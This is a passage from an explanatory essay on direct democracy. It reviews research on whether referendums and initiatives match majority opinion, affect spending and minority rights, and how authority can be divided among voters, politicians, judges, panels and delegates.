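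Wagner's working paper *Unequal Representation and Direct Democracy* (2021) applied Gilens's method to Switzerland. He collected 399 survey questions about possible policy changes between 1987 and 2017, checked whether each change happened in the following years, and tested whose opinions predicted it. Only the opinions of rich and well-educated people had an independent effect. Despite Switzerland's many popular votes, the bias was similar to that found by earlier studies in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. But citizens' initiatives raised issues closer to what the median voter wanted, while the government's own bills mostly reflected the wishes of the affluent and well-educated.

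Wagner has since published a study with almost 50 years of data and a more favourable conclusion, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss direct democracy found to better reflect what citizens want*. It finds that the rich and well-educated still have more influence over policy, but that this influence is more limited than in other countries. The working paper had found outcomes about as unequal as elsewhere. The finding about the agenda is much the same in both. Wagner also finds that Swiss policy changes slowly, largely because of direct democracy, and that this stability benefits all citizens, not just the rich.

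The newer conclusion fits better with how the Swiss system works. The optional referendum lets citizens block a law that serves a minority, but it does little for people who want a change that parliament won't make. They can propose the change through an initiative, but initiatives usually fail. Running campaigns also costs money. Swissinfo cites a study in which the business federation Economiesuisse won 90% of the referendum campaigns it led, though it may have chosen to lead the ones it expected to win.

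American evidence points in a similar direction. Flavin (2013) found that among states with initiatives, policy represented rich and poor more equally where initiatives were easier to put on the ballot and where citizens used them often. Merely having the right didn't produce the same benefit, perhaps because legislators have less to fear from a right that few people can afford to use.

### What a match with the majority leaves out

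A referendum measures only the opinions of those who vote, and in Switzerland slightly under half of eligible citizens do. If 48% vote and 55% of them approve a law, it passes with the support of 26% of eligible citizens. Less educated people vote much less than others, so the result may differ from what the whole population would have chosen. In a doctoral dissertation, Leininger compared Swiss results with surveys that included non-voters. More outcomes were representative than unrepresentative, and they became slightly more representative as turnout rose. On the ten American issues Matsusaka studied, policy matched the opinions of voters and of all citizens almost equally often. Low turnout therefore seems to distort some results without making referendums generally unrepresentative.

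Opinion also changes during a campaign, so congruence depends on when someone measures it. In 1997 Washington State voted on an initiative to require safety training for handgun owners. *Guns in the Ballot Box* reports that support fell sharply in the last weeks as the balance of news coverage and spending changed. It also reports that the most politically aware people changed their minds the most, which makes simple ignorance an unlikely explanation. Voters rejected the initiative by more than two to one. A researcher relying on an early poll could have concluded that the state was ignoring its majority, even though most voters opposed the measure by election day. The result reflects what people thought after hearing both sides, which is an advantage if the campaign informed them but a drawback if it frightened them.

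Swiss voters partly follow their representatives, which explains some of the agreement between parliament and the public. High agreement can mean that members understood what voters wanted or that they persuaded them, and comparing the two sets of votes can't separate these explanations.

Initiatives can bring policy into line with what the majority wants, but they can also make it harder for policy to follow when the majority changes its mind. In 2006, Colorado's voters wrote a ban on same-sex marriage into the state constitution. Within about a decade, most Americans supported same-sex marriage, but a legislature can't repeal a constitutional initiative on its own, so the ban stayed in the text until voters removed it in 2024. Court rulings had made it unenforceable in 2014.

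Most of these studies rely on yes-or-no questions, because that is the only kind on which the majority's preference is always clear. They therefore leave out tax rates and the division of budgets, which take up much of a legislature's time and are where majority cycles are most likely. They also leave out how much people care, so by their measure the council that built the town's bridge against the majority's wishes failed.

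A law also counts as congruent when it matches what a mistaken majority wants. The American towns that voted against fluoride got a perfectly congruent result, and a council that had added it anyway would have scored zero. Some members who vote against their districts may be using their own judgement of the law, as Burke wanted, but most probably aren't weighing each law on its merits, because Matsusaka found that their ideology predicted their votes too well for that.

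## Are policies better, and minorities safer, where citizens decide directly?

People in towns that voted against adding fluoride to their water probably ended up with worse teeth. To find out whether direct voting generally leads to better or worse results, researchers need to compare communities that are alike except in how they decide. Such communities are rare because communities usually choose their own institutions. A thrifty town, for example, may both spend little and insist on a vote on every expense, without either causing the other. The best evidence comes from cases where a lottery or an outside authority chose the procedure.

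### Lotteries in Indonesia and Afghanistan

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages applying for development grants. Each village could propose one general project and one chosen only by women. A lottery assigned 32 villages to the programme's usual method, in which 9 to 15 representatives of the village's hamlets and other local leaders decided at a meeting. On average, about 48 people attended, and the villages had 2,200 inhabitants. In the other 17 villages, every adult could vote by ballot, and 79% did. Under both methods, the options came from earlier meetings in each hamlet.

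| Type of project | General project, popular vote | General project, meeting | Women's project, popular vote | Women's project, meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road or bridge | 59% | 61% | 47% | 32% |
| Water or sanitation | 12% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| Irrigation | 24% | 19% | 12% | 29% |
| Other | 6% | 6% | 6% | 13% |

Voting made almost no difference to the type of general project. The women's votes produced more roads and fewer irrigation schemes, but the sample is so small that this could be chance. Villagers cared more about location than type. Nearly everyone Olken interviewed preferred a second-best project in their own hamlet to their favourite one somewhere else. When all women could vote, their projects were more likely to go to poorer hamlets.

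Poorer women seem to have gained power over which project was chosen but not over which projects were proposed. The types of project that won the women's votes were closer to what village leaders wanted than the types chosen at meetings. Olken suggests that leaders had more say over the proposals from poor hamlets, so women there had to vote for a road if they wanted any project nearby.

Leaders could also influence a popular vote by bargaining, which may be why the general projects changed so little. One village head had planned to steer the project to a hamlet whose support he needed at the next election. When the lottery gave his village a popular vote, he arranged a trade that voters can't easily make among themselves. Another hamlet agreed to vote for that project, and he promised to lobby for a road for them later.

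The popular votes had a much larger effect on how people felt. The share who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher than in the villages with meetings, and satisfaction with the programme was 13 points higher. The share who said they would contribute labour, money or food was about 17 points higher. These differences remained when Olken compared villages that had chosen similar projects in similar places. Men, who had no vote on the women's project, were no more satisfied with it, which suggests that the satisfaction came from taking part.

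Olken's survey ended before the programme decided which proposals to fund, so respondents were judging the choice of proposals rather than the results. The programme eventually funded 23 of the 98 proposals. Approval of the village head didn't change, so their satisfaction didn't extend to local government in general.

*Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) describes a larger trial in 250 Afghan villages. Each village elected a council and received a grant averaging about $30,000. Half the villages chose their projects by secret ballot. In the others, the council held an open meeting and then made the final choice. The council drew up the list of options in both groups.

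About a third of adults attended the meetings, and slightly over 60% voted in the ballots. At the meetings, half the council members spoke, compared with one in eight of the men attending and one in twenty of the women. Monitors judged that the council had decided the outcome entirely by itself in 35% of cases.

Before the lottery, Beath and colleagues asked ten ordinary men, a group of male leaders and a group of influential women in each village which project they would choose. In villages with a ballot, the top-ranked project was less likely to be the favourite of either the male leaders or the influential women, but no more likely to be the favourite of ordinary men. Leaders lost some influence, but it isn't clear who gained it, because nobody had surveyed a random sample of women.

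Men and women in the villages with ballots were more satisfied with their leaders and their economic situation. This is better evidence than the Indonesian survey, because work had begun on 91% of the projects by the time the villagers were asked. The published version, *Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath and colleagues, 2017), also reports that ballots reduced leaders' influence over where projects went. It found no systematic evidence that projects chosen by ballot did more good on average.

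In both trials, then, citizens were more contented when they voted directly, but the projects were no better. The trials also compared ballots with an unusually weak form of representation. The Afghan councillors didn't know whether there would be another election, so they had little to fear from voters. And villagers choosing between a well and a road know far more about the options than most people know about a tax law.

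### Town meetings and councils in Sweden

Rural Swedes traditionally decided local matters at town meetings. From 1919, when nearly all adults gained the vote, the law required places with more than 1,500 inhabitants to elect a council, while smaller places could keep their meetings. Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom (2014), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation*, compared places just above and just below that threshold between 1919 and 1938. Kläy and colleagues used the same method on close elections in Switzerland.

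Poor relief per person was about 8 to 12% lower just below the line. But the rule changed the system in only about 15% of places near it, partly because many smaller places had chosen a council anyway. If those 15% account for the whole gap, town meetings spent 36 to 56% less on the poor than councils did. (The paper's summary says that councils spent 40 to 60% more. Measured from the town meetings' lower spending, the same estimates imply a gap of at least 56%.)

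Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom argue that rich residents could control a meeting more easily than a council. The chairman often came from the local elite and decided what to propose. Anyone could ask for a secret ballot, but voting was usually open, and many farm workers depended on people who could see how they voted. In a sample of meetings where someone demanded a count, average attendance was only 14%, while turnout in council elections was usually above 50%.

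Two further findings support this explanation. The extra relief under councils went to unemployed workers, who had votes and often unions. None went to elderly, disabled and widowed people on permanent relief, who had no vote until 1945. Councils also spent much less on the poor where a single list of candidates stood unopposed than where parties competed. The benefit seems to have come from competition between parties, which town meetings lacked.

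Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom think elites may also be able to capture Californian initiatives and Swiss referendums. The Swedish evidence is a weak basis for that, since Californian and Swiss votes use secret ballots and parties campaign in them. Local leaders had the most influence where a few people dominated an open meeting, which was the direct system in Sweden and the representative one in Afghanistan. In small communities, a secret ballot and high turnout may matter more than whether people vote on policies or for politicians.

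### Spending in the Swiss cantons

Many Swiss cantons require a popular vote on large new items of spending. Lars Feld and John Matsusaka compared cantons between 1980 and 1998 and estimated in 2003 that this requirement reduced spending by 19% in the median canton. But cantons with the requirement might have spent less than others anyway, because their citizens were more careful with money.

To deal with this problem, Funk and Gathmann (2011), in *Does Direct Democracy Reduce the Size of Government?*, collected data going back to 1890 to compare each canton before and after a change in its rules. They also tried to isolate rule changes that were unrelated to spending. They estimated that the mandatory vote reduced spending by 12%, which they call a more modest effect than earlier work had suggested. Making initiatives easier also reduced spending, by 0.6% for each 1% cut in the number of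 signatures required.

Kübler reports that Swiss initiatives haven't raised spending, and that cantons with more direct democracy have lower taxes and less debt. Many critics feared the opposite, and Kübler describes an old argument that a poor majority would use direct democracy to take money from a rich minority.

This probably makes their policies better by the majority standard. A column on VoxEU concludes that voters are more conservative about public money than politicians are, and that popular votes help voters get what they want. It is less clear that their policies are better by the welfare standard, since the farmers who voted down every road repair also kept their taxes low.

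### Who gets a Swiss passport

Spending affects nearly everyone, but Madison was more worried about what a majority might do to a minority. The strongest evidence comes from Swiss votes on citizenship. Foreigners apply to the municipality where they live, and in the 1990s about four-fifths of municipalities let citizens vote on each applicant. Most voted by a show of hands at an assembly. A few held secret ballots and sent voters a leaflet describing each applicant.

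Researchers could compare those leaflets with the results. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) found that an applicant's country of origin mattered more than any other characteristic, including how well they spoke the language. According to the abstract of an earlier version (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2011), the share of no votes was on average about 40% higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from richer parts of Europe. For example, if 35% of voters opposed a German applicant, about 49% would oppose an equally qualified Turkish one.

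In 2003 the Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship were unconstitutional. Applicants have a right to appeal against a rejection, so whoever rejects them has to give a reason, which is impossible in a secret ballot. Assemblies tried to comply by treating objections raised at the meeting as the reasons. In 2004 the court said it would tolerate this only temporarily. Some cantons then required elected councils to decide, and about 600 municipalities had to switch.

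Hainmueller and Hangartner, in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. Under popular votes, about 2% of eligible foreigners became citizens each year. Moving the decision to councils raised that rate by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60%, with a margin of error from 44% to 79%. Within three years the increase had reached 115 to 130%. They calculate that about 12,000 more people became citizens over five years than would have otherwise.

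Several checks suggest that the switch caused the increase:

- Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so people couldn't have timed them to benefit from the change.
- The trend in the municipalities that switched had been normal for the previous five years.
- Municipalities that didn't switch saw no unusual rise.
- The number of people gaining citizenship through marriage to a Swiss citizen didn't change, and a federal office decides those cases.

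Hainmueller and Hangartner explain the difference mainly by the need to give reasons that a court could review, not necessarily by greater tolerance among politicians. A voter could reject a Turkish neighbour without explanation, but a councillor had to justify the decision in public. The gains were largest for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia and in the most xenophobic municipalities, where unjustified rejections had probably been most common. Successful appeals led to more approvals afterwards, but only where councils decided.

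Discussion alone gave applicants little protection. Approvals rose by 72% in municipalities that had voted at assemblies, where people could speak up for an applicant, and by 80% in those that had used secret ballots.

The study is convincing about decisions on individuals, but such decisions are more like court cases than laws. A parliament that passes a general law against a minority rarely has to justify it to a court in the same way. The study also can't separate the effect of having politicians decide from the effect of requiring reasons, because the court's rulings led to both changes at once.

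### Laws about minorities

The evidence on ordinary legislation is more mixed. The political scientist Barbara Gamble found in 1997 that American voters had approved more than three-quarters of the ballot measures that restricted civil rights, but only a third of initiatives and referendums overall. Zoltan Hajnal, Elisabeth Gerber and Hugh Louch replied in 2002 that on most Californian propositions, a majority of Black, Latino and Asian American voters had been on the winning side. But they also found that Latinos often lost on propositions about minorities. Both findings can be true, and a group may reasonably care more about losing a vote on its children's schooling than about usually winning on water bonds.

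Hainmueller and Hangartner point out that counting wins and losses in popular votes doesn't show what a legislature would have done. Matsusaka concluded in 2005 that there was no convincing evidence that direct democracy harms minorities more regularly than legislatures do. Legislatures passed almost all the laws that segregated the American South, and elected leaders interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. This history is a fair reason to be wary of legislatures, but the record of popular votes isn't much better. In 1900 North Carolina's voters approved the literacy test that kept most of the state's Black citizens from voting.

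A closer comparison comes from cases where a legislature and the voters disagreed on the same question. In November 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters approved an initiative to ban new minarets, which the government and parliament had both opposed. The country had four minarets at the time. In 2021, a ban on covering one's face in public, which mainly targeted Muslim women's veils, passed with 51.2%, again against parliament's advice. The case most damaging to direct democracy dates from 1959, when parliament proposed giving women the vote in federal elections and two-thirds of the men who voted said no. Swiss women did not get that right until 1971.

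In 1963 California's legislature banned racial discrimination in much of the state's housing. The following year 65% of voters approved an initiative that overrode the ban, and the US Supreme Court struck the initiative down in 1967. In Florida, by contrast, about 65% of voters chose in 2018 to restore the right to vote to most people who had completed a sentence for a serious crime, a group that is disproportionately Black. The legislature then passed a law requiring them to pay their court fines and fees first.

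These examples don't show how often each side is more generous, and they probably exaggerate conflict because agreement attracts less attention. Minorities can also win votes on their rights, as in 2021, when 64% of Swiss voters upheld a law allowing same-sex marriage.

In June 2026 the Swiss rejected an initiative by the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party to keep the population below ten million. It got 45% of the vote, although the party itself has only about 28% support. Foreign residents, who make up more than a quarter of the population, could not vote on it. The political scientist Georg Lutz, in Gultasli's interview *Prof. Lutz* (2026), thinks many voters were protecting the labour market and Switzerland's relations with the European Union. If so, immigrants were safe mainly because the majority needed them, which protects them less dependably than a right would.

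Lutz thinks critics exaggerate the danger to minorities. Most initiatives fail, and votes like the minaret ban are rare. Parliaments have also banned face veils in France and Denmark and restricted the rights of gay and transgender people in Poland and Hungary. To him, the real weakness is Switzerland's lack of safeguards. A majority can amend the constitution quite easily, and no court can overturn the amendment. Parliament can keep initiatives off the ballot if they violate the most basic rules of international law, such as the bans on genocide and torture, but a minaret ban does not violate those rules.

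Legislatures in other countries can be just as harsh, but that doesn't excuse the Swiss votes, since the Swiss parliament opposed both bans. Swiss minorities and women would have done better if voters hadn't had the final say on citizenship, where the evidence is best, or on minarets and women's suffrage.

### Trust and satisfaction

More than 90% of Swiss citizens say they are satisfied with their democracy, and Kübler believes direct legislation has contributed to this. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that people were happier in cantons where it was easier to hold a popular vote, and that Swiss citizens gained more from this than foreigners, who couldn't vote. Olken cautions that the cantons also had different policies, which could have made people happier. David Dorn and colleagues (2008) found no robust link between direct democracy and happiness after accounting for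 the cantons' languages and religions. The Indonesian and Afghan trials are better evidence that voting on a decision pleases people, although neither shows how long the effect lasts.

Who calls the vote also seems to matter. Moeckli (2026), in *Citizens’ initiatives in Europe*, reports that trust in political institutions tends to be higher in cantons where citizens have stronger rights to start a popular vote. Votes that governments call tend to polarise people and damage trust. The causation in the cantons could run either way, because institutions that people already trust may be more willing to share power.

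A right to start a vote won't build much trust if citizens' proposals never reach one. Of the 46 members of the Council of Europe, 33 give citizens at least one way to start or propose a vote or put a question to parliament. But in Hungary, voters approved only three of the 1,937 initiatives that Moeckli and colleagues counted for the years 1990 to 2020. The authorities ruled most of the others inadmissible before a vote.

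### The Brexit referendum

In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union, and many people have cited the result as a reason to avoid referendums. Most members of parliament had wanted to stay, so the vote changed the policy. In 2025 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that leaving had made the British economy 6 to 8% smaller than it would have been. That is a large loss by the welfare standard, but the estimate doesn't count the control over laws and immigration that many Leave voters wanted.

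Kübler considers Britain a poor guide to direct democracy because it had so little experience of it. The 2016 Brexit vote was only the third UK-wide referendum. Moeckli associates referendums called by governments with polarisation, and the government called this one. Parliament shares the responsibility, because the House of Commons backed the plan by 544 votes to 53 in 2015.

The ballot paper also did not specify how Britain would leave. Britain could have left the European Union but stayed in its single market or its customs union, or left all of them. Some of the 51.9% who voted to leave would probably have preferred remaining to the version of leaving they liked least, so perhaps no single version would have beaten remaining. In March 2019 the House of Commons voted on eight options, including a second referendum, and rejected them all. Swiss voters decide on a written text, which makes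 it much clearer what a yes vote means, though not always how parliament will carry it out.

Swiss voters can also revisit an issue. In 2014, 50.3% approved an initiative to limit immigration, which threatened the country's agreement with the European Union on the free movement of workers. Parliament implemented the initiative so mildly that the agreement survived. In 2020, 61.7% voted against ending the agreement, and the population cap that failed in 2026 could also have ended it.

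British voters had no way to force a second referendum, so the dispute over leaving the European Union went to the general election of December 2019. The Conservatives, who promised to complete the departure, won a majority of 80 seats with 43.6% of the vote. The parties that supported another referendum together won just over half of the votes.

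## Can authority be divided between voters and representatives?

Legally, the Brexit referendum only advised parliament, and nobody had settled beforehand who would decide what form leaving would take. A constitution can divide authority more clearly by assigning each kind of issue to whoever is likely to decide it best. The Swiss rules on referendums roughly do this.

### Voters, politicians and judges

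In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Maskin and Tirole compare three ways of making a decision. Voters can decide by referendum, leave the decision to a politician who has to stand for re-election, or leave it to a judge. "Judge" here means any official whom voters can't remove, such as the head of an independent agency.

Their model has two decisions, one before an election and one after it, and each has a right answer for the whole electorate. Voters' opinion about the answer is right with probability p, which is above a half. Officials always know the answer, but only a share π of them want what voters want, and the rest want the opposite. Officials also enjoy holding office. In the simplest version, voters don't find out before the election whether the first decision was right.

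A politician who values another term more than getting her way will take the popular option even when she knows it is wrong, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. Her first decision is therefore right with probability p, the same as a referendum, and voters learn nothing about her from it because every such politician behaves alike. She faces no election after her second decision, so it is right with probability π, the same as a judge's. On average she gets p + π of the two decisions right, halfway between two referendums (2p) and a judge who makes both decisions (2π). Unless p and π are equal, either the referendums or the judge will do better.

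A politician who cares more about the decision than about office does what she wants. Voters re-elect her only if she took the option they favoured, because that makes it more likely that she shares their aims. The average number of right decisions is then π(1 + π + 2p(1 − π)). This is always higher than the judge's average, since voters can remove an official with the wrong aims. The table shows the averages if 70% of officials share the voters' aims.

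| How often voters are right | Two referendums | Judge | Politician who panders | Politician who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.53 |

With these officials, referendums beat even the politician who doesn't pander once voters are right more than about 75% of the time. Maskin and Tirole expect voters to do well on familiar questions, including those that mostly concern basic values, and badly on technical ones. Near 75%, the best arrangement is a mixture in which an official makes the first decision and, if voters dislike it, they make the second themselves instead of electing somebody new. At exactly 75%, this gives an average of 1.525 right decisions out of two, compared with 1.505 under ordinary re-election and 1.5 with two referendums.

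Elections work much better when results show quickly. If voters will probably learn before the election whether the first decision was right, a politician who badly wants to stay in office makes the right choice even if she has the wrong aims. The average is then 1 + π, or 1.7 in the example, which is higher than every figure in the table. Judges do better when results take years to appear or the right answer takes a lot of work to find. A politician who plans to pander needs only an opinion poll, so she has little reason to study the question. This is one argument for leaving interest rates to an independent central bank.

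Maskin and Tirole then drop the assumption that everyone wants the same thing. Suppose a proposal always suits the majority but sometimes harms a minority by more than the majority gains. Judges do best if such harm is likely, politicians who don't pander if it is moderately likely, and referendums if it is unlikely. For example, suppose 40% of officials side with the majority, 20% side with the minority and 40% weigh up both, and a harmful proposal harms society as much as a good one benefits it. Judges are best if the chance of harm is 50%, politicians if it is 20%, and referendums if it is 10%. Maskin and Tirole interpret the US Constitution as sending decisions that touch a constitutional guarantee to the federal courts, because such decisions may well endanger a minority, and leaving other decisions to elected politicians.

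The Swiss citizenship decisions fit this result, since approvals rose sharply once councillors had to give reasons that a court could review. The evidence for pandering is weaker. American legislators barred by term limits from running again voted with their districts almost as often as other legislators did. The model also assumes officials have perfect knowledge, which real ones lack. Using it requires knowing how often voters are right, which is much of what people disagree about.

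### Taking one issue out of an election

Candidates take positions on many issues at once, which is how the winner in Ostrogorski's paradox could hold three unpopular ones. Besley and Coate's *Issue unbundling via citizens initiatives* (2008) gives three reasons why competition between candidates may not correct this. In their model, two parties disagree about public spending, and most citizens want a particular regulation.

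Since most voters will choose between the parties on spending, party members may pick candidates who share their own views on the regulation. An interest group may pay for the campaigns of candidates who oppose the regulation. Or the regulation's opponents may care enough to change parties over it, while its supporters won't.

For the last case, suppose 100 voters divide evenly between the parties on spending, and in each half 30 want the regulation and 20 oppose it. If only one party opposes the regulation, all 40 opponents vote for that party and it keeps its own 30 supporters of the regulation, so it wins 70 to 30. Both parties therefore oppose the regulation, although a referendum would pass it 60 to 40.

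An initiative lets citizens vote on the regulation alone. Besley and Coate prove that this raises the chance of getting the majority's policy in all three cases, even if the interest group also spends money against the initiative. That is a gain by the majority standard, and they defend initiatives only to the extent that society minds when policy departs from majority opinion on single issues. The parties may do better than an initiative by the welfare standard. If each opponent would lose twice as much as each supporter would gain, the regulation would do more harm than good, and the election protects the 40 people who care most.

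### How initiatives change politicians

When citizens can settle an issue themselves, they have less reason to choose a legislator based on it. Schreiner and Stutzer (2025), in *Direct Democracy and Political Extremism*, argue that this helps moderate candidates. They assume that voters give most weight to the few issues on which their views are extreme, so a voter may support an extremist who agrees with them on one such issue and little else. Those issues are also the most likely to prompt initiatives, which let citizens decide them separately and choose legislators based on other issues.

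Schreiner and Stutzer tested this on elections to the lower houses of American state legislatures between 2002 and 2010. For each standard deviation by which one candidate was more extreme than the other, the more extreme candidate's vote share was 1.5 percentage points lower, and their chance of winning 5.3 points lower, in states with initiatives than in other states. Extreme candidates for the US House of Representatives did no worse in states with initiatives. This fits the theory, since there are no national initiatives, and it suggests that the difference in state elections isn't simply due to more moderate voters.

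Prato and Strulovici (2017), in *The hidden cost of direct democracy*, worry more about the effect on politicians. In their model, an incumbent decides how hard to study whether the country needs a reform, and competent politicians find studying easier. If she misses a needed reform, voters decide whether to keep her. Voters also want a competent politician for matters that initiatives cannot address, such as an international crisis.

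If initiatives become easier to use, voters can more easily pass reforms that incumbents miss, so they have less reason to reward an incumbent for knowing the subject. Incumbents then study less. Because competent politicians also miss more reforms, a missed reform becomes weaker evidence of incompetence. Voters become more willing to forgive it, which gives incumbents even less reason to study. Prato and Strulovici call this a disincentive spiral.

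The table uses numbers chosen for illustration. In this example, the country needs a reform 80% of the time, 44% of politicians are competent, a competent politician is worth 1 to voters on the matters initiatives can't reach, and a needed reform is worth 0.46.

| Cost of correcting a missed reform by initiative | Chance of re-election after missing one | Competent incumbent spots a needed reform | Incompetent incumbent spots one | Benefit to voters |
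|---|---|---|---|---|
| No initiatives allowed | 1% | 79% | 48% | 0.89 |
| 0.30 | 29% | 57% | 34% | 0.84 |
| 0.15 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Free | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.81 |

In this example, voters would be better off without initiatives even if initiatives cost nothing. The example exaggerates by having politicians stop studying altogether, and its result depends on voters forgiving incumbents who miss a reform. In another equilibrium of the model, voters always remove such incumbents, and cheap initiatives do no harm. Prato and Strulovici set this equilibrium aside mainly because, in practice, voters and politicians do seem to behave differently in places that have initiatives.

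Schreiner and Stutzer also cite American studies which found that incumbents in states with initiatives have lower approval ratings, but win re-election more often than incumbents elsewhere when the economy is doing badly. This matches the model's prediction, but it is indirect evidence about how hard politicians work. They contrast it with Matsusaka's 2008 argument that when voters settle some issues by initiative, they can judge a governor on fewer things, such as the economy, which gives governors a stronger reason to perform well. Both effects could be real, so it isn't clear whether initiatives make politicians better or worse overall.

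### Letting turnout decide who decides

It is hard to assign issues in advance because people often don't know how much a question will matter until it comes up. Gersbach and Kolleck (2026), in *Cloud Voting*, propose using turnout to settle this. Their procedure covers a class of two-option decisions named in the constitution, and has four steps:

1. A lottery picks a panel of citizens.
2. Panel members who want to take part vote, and the majority's choice becomes the panel's recommendation.
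3. Parliament considers the same question and makes its own recommendation.
4. The number of panel members who voted determines which recommendation takes effect, under a rule that the constitution fixed beforehand.

In the simplest version, parliament decides if turnout is below some threshold and the panel decides otherwise.

Gersbach and Kolleck assume that citizens all want the same thing from the policy, although it affects some more than others. Learning about the question takes effort, and people make more effort when more is at stake. Informed people are more likely to vote, so high turnout is a sign that the question is important and that the panel's recommendation is reliable. Parliament knows how important the question is and has some evidence about the right policy, but it may be biased towards one option.

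The made-up figures below, for a panel of 1,000 people, show how parliament's bias affects the best rule.

| Panel members who vote | Chance the panel is right | Chance an unbiased parliament is right | Chance a moderately biased parliament is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 80% | 50% |
| 300 | 64% | 80% | 70% |
| 500 | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| 700 | 86% | 80% | 80% |

A parliament with little or no bias always follows its evidence, so its reliability doesn't depend on turnout. The panel becomes more reliable as turnout rises, so the best rule is to let the panel decide when turnout is above a single threshold, which in this example lies between 500 and 700 voters. A heavily biased parliament ignores its evidence on every question, so the panel should always decide.

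A moderately biased parliament follows its bias on small questions and its evidence on large ones. Higher turnout then makes both the panel's and parliament's recommendations more reliable, and either may improve faster. In the table, the panel should decide if 100 people vote, parliament if 300 or 500 do, and the panel if 700 do. Gersbach and Kolleck show that a single turnout threshold isn't always best when bias is moderate, though it may be.

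On average, the best rule does at least as well as always following the panel or always following parliament, since each of those is a possible rule. But Gersbach and Kolleck point out that this comparison holds citizens' learning and turnout fixed and leaves out the cost of running the system. It therefore doesn't guarantee that adopting Cloud Voting would make people better off. The procedure also doesn't improve either recommendation, because it only chooses between them.

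Adopting the rule could easily change turnout, because panel members who side with parliament would have a reason to stay home and keep turnout below the threshold. Existing turnout rules have the same problem. In June 2025, five Italian referendums on job protection and citizenship failed because turnout was about 30%, below the required half, after parties in the governing coalition encouraged people to abstain.

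### Choosing a personal representative

Cloud Voting gives each decision to one body, while proxy voting lets each citizen choose whether to vote on a question or have someone else vote for them. *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting* (Green-Armytage, 2014) describes the origins of proxy voting in the 1960s. Tullock proposed in 1967 that each representative should cast one vote for each person who had chosen them. In 1969 James C. Miller suggested that citizens could also vote on any law themselves through a computer at home. The economist Martin Shubik expected such a system within ten to twenty years, but he worried that it would rush decisions and wanted every referendum held twice, at least six weeks apart.

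Green-Armytage bases his case on two principles, that citizens should be able to vote on collective decisions and that they should be able to hand their vote to anyone they like and take it back. He also argues that delegation helps people vote for what they really want. Suppose Otto doesn't understand budgets, and his vote on school spending is typically 100,000 francs away from what he would want if he did. His neighbour Paula's vote is typically only 20,000 francs away from her own ideal, which is 50,000 francs away from Otto's. Green-Armytage measures the loss by the square of the distance, here in thousands of francs. Otto's expected loss is 10,000 (100²) if he votes himself and 2,900 (50² + 20²) if Paula votes for him.

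Delegation can also make up for low turnout. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) explains that people with central opinions tend to attract the most delegated votes, which reduces the influence of outliers. Suppose six people want to spend 100, 290, 300, 310, 320 and 900 thousand francs, and their town adopts the average of the votes. If only the people who want 100, 300 and 900 vote, the average is 433. If the other three delegate to the voter closest to them, the average is 367, close to the 370 that full turnout would give.

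Liquid democracy also lets delegates pass the votes they hold to someone else. According to *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025), people can choose different delegates for different subjects and take back their vote at any time.

Delegation can leave too many votes with too few people. *Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2021) considers questions with a right answer and gives an example in which one well-known voter is right 80% of the time and everyone else is right two-thirds of the time. If everyone votes independently, a large electorate is almost certain to be right, by the jury theorem. If everyone delegates to the best voter, which seems sensible to each of them, the group is right only 80% of the time.

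Delegation helps when the group is small or poorly informed. If 101 people are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right about 58% of the time, so they should give their votes to someone who is right 80% of the time. But a large enough group of people who are each right 51% of the time will be right more often than that person, so its members should keep their votes.

Kahng and colleagues assume that people delegate only to someone more competent than themselves. They still prove that if voters choose delegates using only what they know about the people around them, any method of delegation that improves on direct voting in some large groups does substantially worse in others. A central system that caps how many votes one person can collect avoids this problem under mild conditions, but someone has to run it, and it has to override some people's choices. In *The Fluid Mechanics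 of Liquid Democracy*, Gölz, Kahng and colleagues propose a gentler solution in which voters name several acceptable delegates and the system spreads the votes among them.

The economist Alessandra Casella and colleagues tested delegation in two experiments for *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022). In theory, letting people delegate their votes to experts can produce better decisions than having everyone vote, but only if people delegate sparingly, because each delegated vote removes an independent opinion. In the experiment with precise theoretical predictions, participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have. Groups in both experiments were right most often when everybody voted, slightly less often when people could abstain, and less often still when they could delegate. Delegation did worst even though the experts were better informed, and experts would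 be harder to identify outside a laboratory.

Political experiments have been small. In 2002 a Swedish group called Demoex won a council seat in Vallentuna, near Stockholm, and its councillor voted according to online polls. The German Pirate Party used liquid democracy to discuss its policies, and one member, a linguistics professor, collected so many delegated votes that Der Spiegel compared his vote to a decree. Kahng and colleagues cite a study which found that members with many votes generally used them reasonably, but a party whose members largely agree is an easy test of the system.

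*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) uses ballots from a vote on local projects in the Swiss town of Aarau. Nobody delegated in that vote, so delegates could not have influenced the voters. In a simulation, abstention changed four of the 16 projects that won funding. Delegation could in principle reverse such changes, but the simulation relies on assumptions about how people would choose delegates. The case for delegation is strongest for people who would otherwise not vote. The experiments give little reason for people who would otherwise vote to delegate instead.

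### Who assigns the issues?

All these schemes require someone to decide which issues go to voters, and often politicians do. Singh (2025) attributes the revival of direct democracy over the past century mainly to referendums that political elites called. Maskin and Tirole cite Matsusaka's 1992 study of 871 Californian ballot propositions, which found that politicians tend to leave questions about who gets what to voters and handle "good government" issues themselves. That may suit politicians who want to avoid blame, but questions about dividing money are the most likely to produce majority cycles.

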